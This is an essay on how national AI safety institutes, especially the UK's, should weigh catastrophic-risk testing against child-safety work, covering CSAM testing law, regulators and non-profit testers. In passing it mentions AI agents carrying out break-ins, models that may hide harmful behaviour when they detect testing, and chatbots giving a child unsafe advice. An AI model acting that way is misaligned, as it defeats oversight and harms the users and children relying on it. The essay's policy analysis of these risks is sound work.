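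The 1 per cent figure could easily be wrong. An institute can also reduce risk by advising ministers, and a warning that led to a good law might improve the safety of models its staff had never tested. On the other hand, an attacker who finds one model well guarded may turn to another. Nobody has measured what share of the risk an institute removes, and the comparison depends on that share as much as on the probability of disaster.

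### Premise 2: what an institute does best

Comparative advantage concerns what an organization gives up by doing one task instead of another. Suppose that each month an institute's team can complete either ten tests of whether models help with weapons or ten tests of how chatbots treat teenagers. A regulator's team can complete either one weapons test or eight chatbot tests. The institute is better at both. If the institute does only weapons tests and the regulator does only chatbot tests, the public gets ten weapons tests and eight chatbot tests. If they swap, the public gets one weapons test and ten chatbot tests.

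The AI Security Institute's lead is clearest where the relevant knowledge is secret. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a biological weapon, testers need to know what real groups have tried and where they got stuck. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, quoted in Professional Security's *AI safety report*, says biological and chemical risks are hard to assess because much of the relevant research is classified. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the national security community, and says these partnerships give it deep insight into existing threats.

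The head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, spoke publicly in October 2026 about rogue actors' interest in using AI for biological weapons, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). A university researcher could learn from the speech that this interest exists, but researchers with security clearance may be able to find out who is interested and what help they have looked for.

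Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at the UK institute, explains in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that slow and restrictive clearance procedures can keep experts who have not lived in Britain for long out of classified discussions. Secrecy may therefore prevent some of the best people to test a model from discussing the threat they are testing for.

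The other part of the advantage is early access to models. Parallel Parliament records that the government told Parliament the institute had tested more than 30 models and that its findings had led to changes before release. But companies grant this access voluntarily, and the 17-day interruption in autumn 2026 showed how easily it can stop. This weakens the premise that the institute has an advantage but doesn't refute it, because most other bodies never get such access. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from the institute's.

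A more serious problem is that early access is useful for studying almost any harm. A tester who has a model three weeks before release can ask it about pathogens or pose as a suicidal fourteen-year-old. Clearances do favour work on weapons and cyberattacks, but they matter less for loss of control, where much of the evidence comes from watching how models behave. So early access is a good reason for an institute to test models, but not a reason to test them only for catastrophic risk.

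#### Don't companies already test for this?

Developers test their own models for dangerous abilities, and they know those models far better than any outsider does. An institute that repeated these tests would add little, even if the danger were large.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology anticipated this objection in 2023, arguing that companies' safety research had no common standard of quality or consistency. Three years later, the committee's MPs still listed the lack of independent verification among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Companies also have a commercial reason to release their models, and some control over what outsiders see. According to a transcript he published, Liam Byrne, one of those MPs, told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. There could be good security reasons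 for the redactions, but readers can't judge them without seeing the evidence.

Independent testing is therefore worth having, but a national institute is no longer the only body that could provide it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe growing competition from other public bodies and American nonprofits, and advise the UK institute to focus on work where it can add unique value. As its competitors improve, this will increasingly be work that needs classified information. Cavanaugh and Camilleri give funding other people's research and leading the public sector's use of AI as examples of what to avoid, and don't mention child safety.

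### Premise 3: who else could do it

There is a good argument for the British government's policy of leaving most AI to existing regulators. Ofcom, specialist police, the Internet Watch Foundation and many charities already work to protect children. Far fewer organisations can help a minister worried about an AI system escaping its operators' control.

Wallich says that many more people are working to make AI more capable than to prevent catastrophic AI risk. That is a reason to expand safety work, but it doesn't show that catastrophic risk is more neglected than harms to children. Showing that would also require counting the people able to test chatbots for their effects on teenagers, and there may be very few of them.

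Some catastrophic risks are also much less neglected than others. The Straits Times reports that the National Cyber Security Centre has told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. The government is also bringing in a law that toughens security rules for essential services and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The institute can still help by forecasting what models will be able to do. But the argument from neglect is stronger for loss of control, because no comparable agency or industry works on it.

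The main weakness of the premise is that a body may have a duty to protect children but be unable to carry it out. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* suggests that frontier AI may need more centralised oversight, which supports the premise, but also warns that many regulators lack resources, powers and technical expertise in AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that no single body coordinates AI regulation, and that some people harmed by AI will have no means of redress. It credited the government with taking important steps on some risks, especially those to national security. The committee focused mainly on discrimination, privacy and legal remedies, so its findings are only indirect evidence about chatbots and children.

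One reply is that the government should fund weak regulators properly and leave the institute alone. That is probably right in the long run, since a regulator can order a company to change its product and the institute can't. But people who can test advanced models are scarce, and a larger budget doesn't immediately produce more of them.

Until it does, the comparative advantage argument has a gap. In the earlier example, the regulator could complete eight chatbot tests a month. If it can't do any, specialisation produces ten weapons tests and no chatbot tests. If the institute moved a tenth of its team's time to chatbots, it could complete nine weapons tests and one chatbot test. Whether that would be better depends on what the tenth weapons test would have found.

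### Premise 4: acting before the first disaster

Aviation became safe largely by learning from accidents. After a crash, investigators look for the cause and regulators change the rules. This works because one crash leaves the rest of aviation intact and there is time to act before the next one.

Bengio argues that governments can't wait for the worst AI risks to cause harm before responding. Someone could develop a pathogen in secret, and it could spread while defenders were looking for a cure. Laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up, and nobody knows how soon AI will match human experts. British politicians have made similar arguments. Opening a Commons debate in December 2025, the MP Iqbal Mohamed warned that if Parliament didn't regulate AI at the right time, "it might be too late" to regain control, according to Westminster Brief. Computer Weekly reported that the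 AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the institute's job as understanding AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact".

Open-weight models leave especially little time to act. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. Open-weight models trail closed ones on hacking by four to seven months, less than a third of the two years a law might take to pass. The institute has also told the Prime Minister that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

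Kasirzadeh makes the best case against this premise. Aircraft inspections developed into today's strict airworthiness rules through decades of learning from failures. Kasirzadeh accepts that AI poses fundamentally different challenges, but argues that AI safety could develop in a similar way, helped by a confidential database of near misses. The break-ins by AI agents in July 2026 are some evidence for this view, since they taught developers and governments a good deal without killing anyone.

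This works much better for cyberattacks, where small cases are common, than for biology, where a deadly engineered pathogen might arrive without any smaller outbreak to give warning. Loss of control is somewhere in between, because agents already misbehave in minor ways, but a system that can tell when it is being tested might hide the behaviour that matters most. The Lords committee that thought fears for human existence were exaggerated still said that catastrophic risks couldn't be ruled out, and noted the lack of early-warning indicators. Premise 4 is therefore strong for biology, fairly strong for loss of control and weaker for cyberattacks.

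Early work cannot find every risk. Wallich points out that some surface only once companies and public agencies are using a system. Waiting can harm children too. If companion chatbots damage children's attachment, the results of a ten-year study will come after its subjects have grown up. A government could still use those results to protect younger children, but after a loss of control over AI it might not be able to use what it had learned.

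### Premise 5: does "nearly all" follow?

If the first four premises are true, an institute should put more effort into catastrophic risk than into anything else, probably well over half of its total. But justifying "nearly all" also requires that even the least useful project on catastrophic risk does more good than the most useful project on children. The premises can't establish this because they compare whole subjects, not individual projects. Someone could accept all four and still think that an institute with more than 80 automated cyber evaluations should build its first long-conversation test with a simulated teenager before adding another cyber evaluation.

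Some work on child safety uses the same advantages that suit an institute to work on catastrophic risk. Testing before release whether a model's safeguards block CSAM requires early access, skill in attacking safeguards and a close relationship with the police, all of which the UK institute has. A ten-year study of how chatbots affect children's attachment requires none of these, so the argument for concentrating on catastrophic risk gives the institute good reason to leave it to others.

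#### Public support

A body that ignores harm voters can see may lose their support, and then its budget. In a Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), a peer quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, as saying that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". The criticism concerned AI policy in general, so it is weak evidence of what the public wants from the UK institute. Kasirzadeh argues more directly that a narrow focus on extinction can erode trust in AI governance, and that visible short-term benefits can help sustain work on long-term dangers.

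Spending on visible harms could plausibly help an institute keep public support for its work on catastrophic risk, but this is a weaker reason for the spending than protecting children. Suppose an institute spends 5 per cent of its budget on visible harms purely to protect its work on catastrophic risk, and that losing public support would cost it half its budget. The spending pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of that cut by about ten percentage points, which is a lot to expect from a small programme unless the institute is already in political trouble.

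#### Who defines "catastrophic"?

The conclusion also depends on the meaning of "safety", which people can stretch. When renaming the institute, Kyle counted fraud among the "serious AI risks". Matt Clifford, who worked on the Bletchley summit, told MPs that unacceptable bias was a safety risk, according to a transcript published by the UK Parliament. Mohamed began the Commons debate by defining AI safety in terms of weapons, cyberattacks and escape from human control, and soon turned to mental health emergencies among chatbot users.

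An institute's staff could honestly stretch "catastrophic" to suit their own skills. Specialists in hacking know how a small intrusion could grow into a national emergency, so they may count work on ordinary intrusions as work on catastrophic risk. If no one on the staff knows how a faulty chatbot update could endanger thousands of teenagers, no one will argue that work on chatbots should count too.

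The best remedy is for someone outside the institute to write the definition. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee includes the lack of risk thresholds and definitions of acceptable harm among the ten gaps it identifies, and argues that a government accountable to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept. Ministers could set a minimum number of deaths, say how hard the damage must be to reverse, and apply the same test to every subject. Work on small intrusions would then count only as far as it helped to predict or prevent large ones, and most work on fraud wouldn't count. The institute would still spend most of its time on weapons, severe cyberattacks and loss of control, but a chatbot fault that could kill enough teenagers at once to meet the minimum would also qualify.

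## The case for a dedicated child-safety function

Even with a fixed threshold like that, an institute would have little reason to study a chatbot fault that killed one teenager at a time. Many campaigners want stronger protection against such harms, and one way to provide it is a team or body with its own staff, budget and duty to study AI's effects on children. The argument for it runs roughly like this:

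1. AI is already harming children.
2. Children differ from adults in ways that ordinary tests miss.
3. Some of the necessary tests can't happen without the state.
4. Governments owe children special protection.
5. Without its own staff and duty, work on children gets dropped when a larger threat appears.
6. Therefore governments should have a dedicated child-safety function.

The conclusion leaves open whether that function belongs inside an AI safety institute.

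### Harm that is already happening

Chris Sherwood, chief executive of the British children's charity NSPCC, describes a 16-year-old boy whose father shouted at him and kicked him (*Children must not be collateral damage in the race to AI*, PoliticsHome, 2026). The boy asked an AI for advice, and it told him to stay calm and not provoke his father. A 17-year-old girl told Childline, the NSPCC's helpline, that she used AI to count her calories so that she "stays in a certain bracket".

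One objection is that a harm isn't larger or easier to prevent just because it is happening now, and AI-assisted cyberattacks are happening now too. Helpline calls also can't show how common a problem is or how much of it AI causes. The boy was in danger from his father, and nobody knows what the boy would have done without the chatbot.

Official statistics also need careful reading. In November 2025, the UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) announced that reports of AI-generated CSAM had more than doubled in a year, from 199 to 426. Its notes show that the number of images and videos fell over the same period, from 6,459 to 5,560. Each report refers to a web page, which may hold one image or hundreds.

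The better defence of this premise is that people working on a present harm can find out whether they are succeeding. *We Make Sure Kids' Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* (Reed, 2026) gives American examples. Deaths from burning children's clothes fell from one a week to two a year within a decade of a federal agency starting to test the fire resistance of children's pyjamas. After a private laboratory toughened its standards for hairdryers, electrocutions fell from 13 a year to one in seven years. Other changes, such as safer wiring, may explain part of both declines. But the testers could see the deaths fall, whereas an institute trying to prevent the first engineered pandemic has no similar count to track. Child-safety work has this advantage only if somebody counts the harm, and so far nobody does that for chatbots.

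### What ordinary tests miss

The boy's conversation also shows how a chatbot can fail a child without producing anything forbidden. "Stay calm and don't react" is reasonable advice for an adult with a bad-tempered colleague, but giving it to a child who lives with his abuser may help keep the abuse hidden. A tester searching for banned content would pass that reply. To recognise the failure, the tester would need to know that the user was a child and how a child-protection worker would have responded.

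The risks also vary with a child's age. A 10-year-old may believe whatever a chatbot tells them, while a 17-year-old may be better at hiding an eating disorder from it. Testers would need to simulate children of several ages and have specialists judge the chatbot's replies to each.

Short tests can also miss rare failures. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is harmful. A test conversation with 10 replies has about a 1 per cent chance of containing a harmful one, while a teenager who receives 500 replies from a companion chatbot has a 39 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The real gap could be wider, since there is some evidence that harmful replies become more likely as conversations go on.

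Simulated conversations can't measure effects on attachment or development, which require long studies of real children. Reed reports that a third of American teenagers are as willing to talk to an AI companion as to a human, but a survey can't show whether this harms them.

Adults are vulnerable too. A widower may spend his evenings with a companion chatbot, and a chatbot may agree with the delusions of someone with psychosis. An 18-year-old in crisis is much like a 17-year-old. If tests of long conversations protect all of them, a team for vulnerable users might do more good than a team for children.

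Engineers could build the same long-conversation tests for every group. This is a good objection to a team that studies only children, but a weaker one to having child specialists. Somebody would still need to know how 13-year-olds talk about distress, obtain parents' consent for research, and act if a child disclosed abuse during a study. Effects on development also have no close equivalent in adults. Institutes should probably share the testing tools and keep the child specialists.

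### Tests that need the state

Developers usually test a safeguard by trying to get past it. With CSAM, this puts the tester at risk of prosecution, because if the safeguard fails, the tester has made an illegal image. British law prohibits making or possessing CSAM whether it shows a real child or an invented one.

Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies were "legally blocked" from testing whether their models could generate child sexual abuse material, or faced significant legal risk if they did. Developers therefore couldn't tell when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked. Most companies relied on "indirect and imperfect methods" instead, according to AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*.

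#### The testing defence

The Crime and Policing Bill originally let ministers authorise tests only to investigate AI image generators for child sexual abuse. On 12 November 2025 the government proposed a broader power that would also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent. Hanson said it would extend to advice on grooming techniques. Introducing the change in the House of Lords, a minister said that developers and public safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026).

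Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) doesn't itself make any test lawful. Several steps have to follow:

1. The Secretary of State drafts regulations that create a defence to the relevant offences, after consulting the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities on anything within their powers.
2. Parliament approves the regulations.
3. The Secretary of State authorises particular testers. This step needs no vote.
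4. An authorised tester may then check whether a technology can create prohibited material, or whether somebody built or adapted it to do so.

The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation and let ministers change, suspend or withdraw it. They can also impose fees and make a breach of the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The UK institute is working with the Home Office to consult industry, child-safety organisations, police and academics on the conditions. The aims are to stop material from leaking, set limits on the testing and protect the wellbeing of the researchers who do it.

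Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but there was no public sign of the regulations by early December. Direct testing was therefore probably still unlawful for most developers seven months after the Act passed. Some delay is defensible, because loose rules could let abuse images leak or give offenders an excuse for having them. But the delay does more harm as developers release better image and video models that they haven't been able to test directly.

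The Act also creates an offence of making or supplying an AI tool designed to produce CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers. The official text of the Act still marks the offence as not in force.

#### Who has to do the testing?

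Ministers gave AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation as examples of possible testers. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* notes that the Secretary of State could also authorise people inside government departments. That would allow the UK institute to run tests, but the Act doesn't require it to. The state therefore has to authorise the testing, but a company or charity can carry it out.

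Testers may also be able to avoid making the images at all. WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, a press release from July 2026, describes a way to audit a model for harmful capabilities without generating any output. If this works well, it would be better than direct testing in cases where either method could answer the question, because it would create no illegal material and testers would not have to view any. But someone would first have to measure how often the indirect method is right, and comparing it with direct tests on CSAM would require legal authority.

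The best argument for a state tester is its independence. Developers have a commercial interest in releasing their models, which is as relevant to child-safety tests as to weapons tests, and a charity may lack the engineers to check their results. The UK institute could check a sample of those results without repeating all the developers' work.

#### Permission and obligation

When the new power was announced, the NSPCC's Rani Govender welcomed it but said that testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. Baroness Kidron, who founded the children's digital rights organisation 5Rights, made the same point in the House of Lords on 2 March 2026. She called the power "permission, not obligation" in the debate, which is reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026).

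Kidron's amendment would have required companies to assess the risk that people could use their services to create CSAM, and to reduce any risk they found within 14 days of finding it. The National Crime Agency would have held companies not covered by the Online Safety Act to the same standard. One supporter said a legal duty to assess the risk would help parents who sued for damages.

Whether the law permits or requires testing matters because the companies that volunteer are probably the more careful ones. A careless company can avoid awkward findings by not testing, and this breaks the law only if testing is required.

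The Opposition's spokesman, Lord Davies, asked what standard the companies' own assessments would have to meet and what would happen if one were superficial. Kidron replied that Parliament usually creates a power first and leaves the guidance to Ofcom and the government. For the government, Hanson argued that the amendment duplicated the Online Safety Act and could create legal uncertainty. He pointed to a government amendment, tabled that day, that would bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. Kidron said officials had told her it would not cover the underlying generative models. She insisted on a vote, which she expected to lose. The Act's sections on testing contain no duty to test.

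Kidron had the stronger argument about incentives, but companies would struggle to meet an obligation properly before the permission takes effect, because they would have to assess a risk they couldn't lawfully test for. It would make sense for ministers to finish the regulations first, then require developers of capable image and video models to test under them.

#### The protocol with Thorn

The UK institute acknowledges that testing before release can't stop the misuse of open-weight models, and it published a safety protocol with the child-protection organisation Thorn partly to deal with this. The protocol is for developers and the platforms that host models or make them available to users.

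It sets out principles to help developers design models that are harder to misuse or adapt for making CSAM. It suggests that hosting platforms adopt monitoring, access controls and procedures for responding to misuse. It also identifies unsolved problems, such as reliably detecting CSAM in training data, where Amazon's scanner had produced many false positives.

The protocol is voluntary, so its value depends on how many organisations adopt it, and hosting platforms that ignore abuse are unlikely to do so. It is still useful evidence of what an institute can do without running direct tests. The institute also plans to explore funding external research and to map how offenders create and exchange the material, so that it can find the best points to intervene.

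#### Why chatbots are different

The legal argument mostly doesn't extend to chatbots. The testing defence can cover text that is itself illegal, such as advice on grooming, but nobody needs a special defence to check whether a chatbot encourages a user who says they are 14 to self-harm. Common Sense Media has run thousands of prompts on similar subjects using ordinary accounts.

Outside testers lack records of what chatbots say to real children. The state could help, since Ofcom can require information from companies that the Online Safety Act covers, while the UK institute can only request it. For chatbots, then, the need for state involvement is an argument for a regulator with good technical staff, or for a research team that can use what the regulator collects.

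### What governments owe children

Every UN member state except the United States has ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Article 3 makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" in decisions that concern children, and Article 34 requires states to protect them from sexual exploitation and abuse. In 2021 the UN committee that monitors the treaty issued General comment No. 25, which explains how these rights apply in the digital environment. The comment is influential but isn't binding in the way the treaty is.

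More than 100 organisations, including Save the Children and Amnesty International, issued a joint statement based on these texts before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The 5Rights Foundation's *100 organisations call for mandatory safety testing of AI used by children* describes the coalition's ten proposed measures. One, "precertification", would require companies to show that systems affecting children are safe before selling them. Others would punish companies that contribute to violations of children's rights, and prohibit manipulative design and commercial exploitation.

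Governments have promised to protect children, but precertification would be a new legal duty for companies. The coalition is therefore only half right when it says that its proposals are obligations governments have already accepted. The Convention does not require a team of AI testers, and a government could reasonably keep its promise in other ways, such as age limits, more police or better mental health services.

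Children would also die in a catastrophe. Article 6 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child recognises every child's right to life, which an engineered pandemic would threaten on a far larger scale than any chatbot. A government could therefore also cite the convention to defend spending most of an institute's budget on reducing the risk from biological weapons.

The duty is better understood as a minimum than as a ranking of priorities. It leaves open what share of its testing budget a government should spend on children, but makes it hard to justify having nobody responsible for a known form of abuse. Precertification would also require technical staff to decide what counts as proof of safety and check what companies submitted. That would be a large job, because "systems affecting children" could include almost every general chatbot.

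### Would the subject survive a larger threat?

Reed argues that the dozen or so national safety institutes focus mainly on national security rather than on young people. The Prime Minister's statement of 30 November 2026 fits this account. In the transcript Byrne published, Burnham proposed four principles for AI: human control, transparency, independent verification and using AI for good. None is specific to children, although transparency and verification could apply to companion chatbots. The omission is weak evidence that ministers have dropped child safety, since the MPs had asked about cyberattacks and loss of control.

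There is also good evidence against the premise. The UK institute had no dedicated child-safety function, yet it took up CSAM, helped shape the testing law and wrote the protocol with Thorn while AI's hacking ability was improving rapidly. The Home Office's interest probably protected the work, which suggests that a strong partner can sometimes substitute for a separate budget.

Research on attachment and learning needs protected staff more than work on safeguards does, because it depends on long studies. If managers borrow a safeguards team for three months to deal with an emergency, the team can run most of its model tests when it returns. If they borrow a team that is following children for five years, it can't recover the interviews it missed, and some families will have dropped out.

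Protecting child-safety staff from reassignment has a drawback, because a real emergency may be a good reason to move them. The drawback is small for child psychologists, who would be little help with a pathogen or a break-in by AI agents, but larger for the engineers who build tests, since they could be useful almost anywhere in an institute.

#### Don't regulators already have this duty?

Ofcom has a legal duty to protect children online, and it can punish companies. On 16 November 2026 it published stronger rules in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026). Large platforms will have to detect child sexual abuse material in publicly shared content, including images nobody has identified before (Martin, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, 2026). Platforms will also have to ban adults who share such material or groom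 children. If Parliament approves, the rules will take effect in February 2027.

These measures are stronger than anything an institute could impose, and a second regulator for the sharing of illegal images would be wasteful. But they apply after an image exists, so they don't establish whether an unreleased model can make one. They also wouldn't have improved the advice the boy received about his father. Sherwood similarly complains that the Crime and Policing Act tackles criminal material but does little about everyday chatbot harms that break no law.

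Ofcom could take on more of this work if it hired people who can test models and Parliament extended its powers. The objection is therefore a good reason not to create another body with enforcement powers, but it isn't evidence that regulators already have the technical knowledge they need.

### What campaigners and the public want

Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the NSPCC made four demands of government in *Over three quarters of the UK public want child safety checks*. The first three were that AI companies accept a duty of care towards children, that the law make this duty binding, and that children be at the centre of decisions about AI. The fourth, that government, academia and regulators build the capacity to study AI's risks to children, comes closest to calling for a dedicated child-safety function.

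Most campaigners want new duties for companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation is unusual in proposing that a government AI safety institute, CAISI, test the chatbots minors use most.

| Campaigner | Main request | Who would test or assess |
|---|---|---|
| 5Rights coalition | Proof of safety before sale | Companies would have to supply the proof |
| NSPCC | Binding duty of care and mandatory testing for CSAM | Mainly companies, with research by public bodies |
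| Kidron | Compulsory risk assessments and prompt repairs | Companies, under Ofcom and the National Crime Agency |
| Reed | Independent testing of young people's AI | Common Sense Media's non-government institute |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | National benchmarks for minors' safety | CAISI |

The NSPCC also published a survey of 3,356 people across the United Kingdom by the polling company Savanta. Of those surveyed, 89 per cent had some level of concern that "this type of technology may be unsafe for children", and 78 per cent preferred safety checks on new generative AI products, even if these caused delays, to a speedy roll-out without them.

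With a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be only about 1.4 percentage points, so the wording is a bigger problem than the sample. "Some level of concern" combines people who are slightly uneasy with people who are frightened. The headline refers to "child safety checks", but the NSPCC describes the choice as being about safety checks in general, so someone worried only about biological weapons could have given the same answer. The survey also didn't ask people to weigh the checks against other uses of the money or the testers.

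Even a perfectly worded poll would measure which work people want done, which may not be the work where an extra tester would do the most good. People notice harms they can picture, and harm to a child is easier to picture than a failure of human control over AI. Public opinion is still relevant in a democracy, particularly on whether to delay a product, because the public has to wait for the product's benefits. It is much less useful for choosing between two technical projects.

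Children's own priorities may also differ. 5Rights and its partners consulted more than 1,100 children in 49 countries, and the most common concern, at 68 per cent, was algorithms amplifying fake information. The sample averages about 22 children per country, so it can't represent the world's children. But an agency that claimed to act for children would have to explain why it was studying companion chatbots before the problem they raised most often.

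### In government, or inside an institute?

Present harm and the duty to protect children are reasons for somebody in government to do this work, but they don't favour an AI safety institute over a regulator or a health department. The gaps in ordinary tests don't favour an institute either, though its engineers could help build the simulated conversations.

The strongest case for doing child-safety work inside an institute is for testing unreleased models for CSAM, once the regulations allow it, because this testing would use access and skills the UK institute already has. It would justify a small specialist team, but the Home Office would still decide who may test.

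The fear that a larger threat will crowd out children is an argument against placing a child-safety team inside an AI safety institute. The team would answer to directors whose most urgent letters to the Prime Minister concern loss of control over AI. Ministers would have to protect the team's budget and write its duty into the institute's remit, or it could disappear in the first emergency.

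## Where a child-safety function could sit

Ministers who doubt that a child-safety team would survive inside an AI safety institute could put it in a regulator, leave the work to a non-profit, or help set up an international body. Five criteria help compare these arrangements: access to models, power to compel companies, expertise on children, independence from companies, and durability.

The access testers need depends on what they are trying to find out. They need a new image model before its release to check whether it can produce CSAM. They need the finished product to check whether a chatbot mishandles a suicidal teenager, because developers add age prediction, memory and parental alerts around the model. Measuring how often real children get harmful replies requires records of real conversations, which only the companies hold.

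### A unit inside an AI safety institute

A child-safety unit inside the UK institute could use the institute's early access to models and build on its CSAM work. It could also form a partnership like the one the criminal misuse team has with the Home Office. If the health or education department supplied child specialists, the unit would gain expertise and a sponsor with a reason to defend it.

The institute is worse placed to study chatbots. Access to a model doesn't necessarily include access to the version of a product made for teenagers, with its alert system, and the institute has no power to demand conversation records.

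Because the institute depends on developers' goodwill, its child-safety work could also jeopardize its work on catastrophic risk. If the unit published a damning report on a popular chatbot, the developer could refuse to share its next model, and the institute couldn't run either its weapons tests or its chatbot tests on it. The institute's directors could foresee this and soften the report even if the company made no threat.

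Reporting faults privately would reduce that danger. It is a sensible way to handle weak safeguards against CSAM, since publishing the weakness could help offenders. It works less well for companion chatbots, because parents can't avoid a bad product if only its developer and the government know about the problem.

### A regulator

Ofcom has legal powers that the institute lacks. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, it can demand information from the companies it regulates and make them run a specified test while its officials watch remotely. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. When a child has died, it can also help a coroner by obtaining information about the child's use of a service. This information could fill some of the gaps in the evidence on chatbots and suicide.

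Ofcom is also fairly independent of the companies financially. Large companies fund its online safety work through fees that the Act requires them to pay, so a company that dislikes a report can't withdraw its money.

#### Which chatbots the law covers

These powers help only if the law covers the product. Parliament designed the Online Safety Act mainly for social media and search engines. In 2024 Ofcom said that the Act covers a chatbot if, for example, users can share its output with one another or it searches several websites. A companion chatbot that does neither, and chats privately with one teenager at a time, could fall outside the Act.

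During the debates on the Crime and Policing Bill, the government answered Baroness Kidron by proposing to bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. This would close part of the gap, but it is hard to decide whether a chatbot's reply is illegal. Encouraging someone to kill or seriously harm themselves is a crime in England only if the person doing it intends that effect. Under the Act, the test for automated content depends on the state of mind of whoever is assumed to control the bot. A company whose chatbot encourages self-harm presumably doesn't intend it, so its lawyers could argue that the reply was not illegal content.

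The Act's separate duties to protect children would fit better. If children are likely to use a service, these duties require it to keep them away from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, even if the material is legal. Extending these duties to every chatbot that children use would do more than extending the illegal content duties. The duties might still allow the advice to the boy with the violent father, because it encourages none of these things.

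#### Australia and the United States

Australia's eSafety Commissioner is an example of a regulator for children that has lasted. It began in 2015 with responsibility only for children, and in 2017 the government extended its role to cover all Australians. In October 2025 the commissioner sent legal notices to four companion chatbot companies, including Character.AI, requiring them to explain how they protected children from sexual conversations and encouragement of self-harm. A company that ignored its notice risked a fine of up to A$825,000 a day. The commissioner also registered industry codes that have covered companion chatbots since March 2026.

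Widening the office's duties can be defended, since adults can be victims of online abuse too and a larger office may be harder to abolish. But the children's regulator lost its exclusive focus on children within two years, even though no catastrophic risk was competing for its attention.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character.AI, to answer questions about companion chatbots. The FTC asked how they tested for harm to children before and after release, how they approved chatbot characters, and how they made money from users' engagement. CAISI has no power to order companies to answer such questions.

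The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such studies can take years. The commission sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. If this inquiry took as long, a 13-year-old who started using a companion chatbot when it began would be nearly an adult when it ended, and the product would have changed many times. The FTC can act faster against a specific deception, such as a promise of parental alerts that never arrive, but it has to find the deception first.

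The general weakness of regulators here is that they can make a company hand over evidence but may lack staff who can judge its quality. They also tend to get involved late. Ofcom can watch a test of a service that is already running, but it has no general right to examine an unreleased model.

### A non-profit

Common Sense Media launched its Youth AI Safety Institute on 5 May 2026 with a budget of $20 million a year, twice CAISI's. Hendrix (2026) interviewed the institute's head, Bruce Reed, in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*. Reed was deputy chief of staff in the Biden White House and led the work on Biden's executive order on AI.

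The institute sets standards for what is acceptable for children, tests products against them and publishes ratings. Reed thinks setting the standards is harder than the engineering. He points out that Common Sense has spent 20 years judging what suits children of different ages, and argues that AI companies are neither trusted to make these judgements nor good at making them. Common Sense's experience gives it an advantage over an AI safety institute. Engineers can build a test for whether a chatbot gave a hotline number, but deciding whether it should flirt with a 17-year-old takes a different kind of knowledge.

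Reed may be underestimating how hard the engineering is, though. As Hendrix said to him, AI products are difficult to test in a standardised way because they change often and behave differently in different contexts. A film that Common Sense rated in 2010 hasn't changed since, but a chatbot rated in August may be running on a different model by October.

A non-profit also can't settle a factual dispute with a company. OpenAI hasn't published the data it used to contest the finding on hotline referrals, and the institute can't make it do so. A regulator with power over the product could have asked for the data.

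The institute can work quickly, publish what it finds and embarrass companies. It could test the teenage version of ChatGPT within days of launch because it needed nobody's permission to open an account. But because it relied on opening an account, it had no access to the product before children did.

#### Who pays for it

The institute's funders include philanthropies, wealthy individuals, Pinterest, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation is the non-profit that controls OpenAI. It held about a quarter of the company's shares after a restructuring in October 2025, so much of its wealth depends on the success of OpenAI, whose products the institute rates.

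Common Sense Media and OpenAI also have a political connection. In January 2026 they agreed to support a single California ballot measure on children's use of AI, after backing rival ones. The compromise may have been good for children, and it doesn't put Common Sense Media under OpenAI's control, but working together could make it harder for the organisation to criticise the company.

Reed told Hendrix that companies have no say in the tests, the results or what the institute publishes, and that companies shout at Common Sense "all the time" over its ratings. He also said the institute will leave campaigning to its parent organisation. That separation is useful, though the institute and its parent share a name and a reputation.

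The ratings give Reed some support. Before the institute existed, Common Sense had rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Anthropic's Claude "moderate risk". Both chatbots have a donor behind them, so donor influence would not easily explain Claude's milder rating. The later rating of ChatGPT for Teens is better evidence, because the institute gave it its worst label, "unacceptable risk", after the OpenAI Foundation had provided money.

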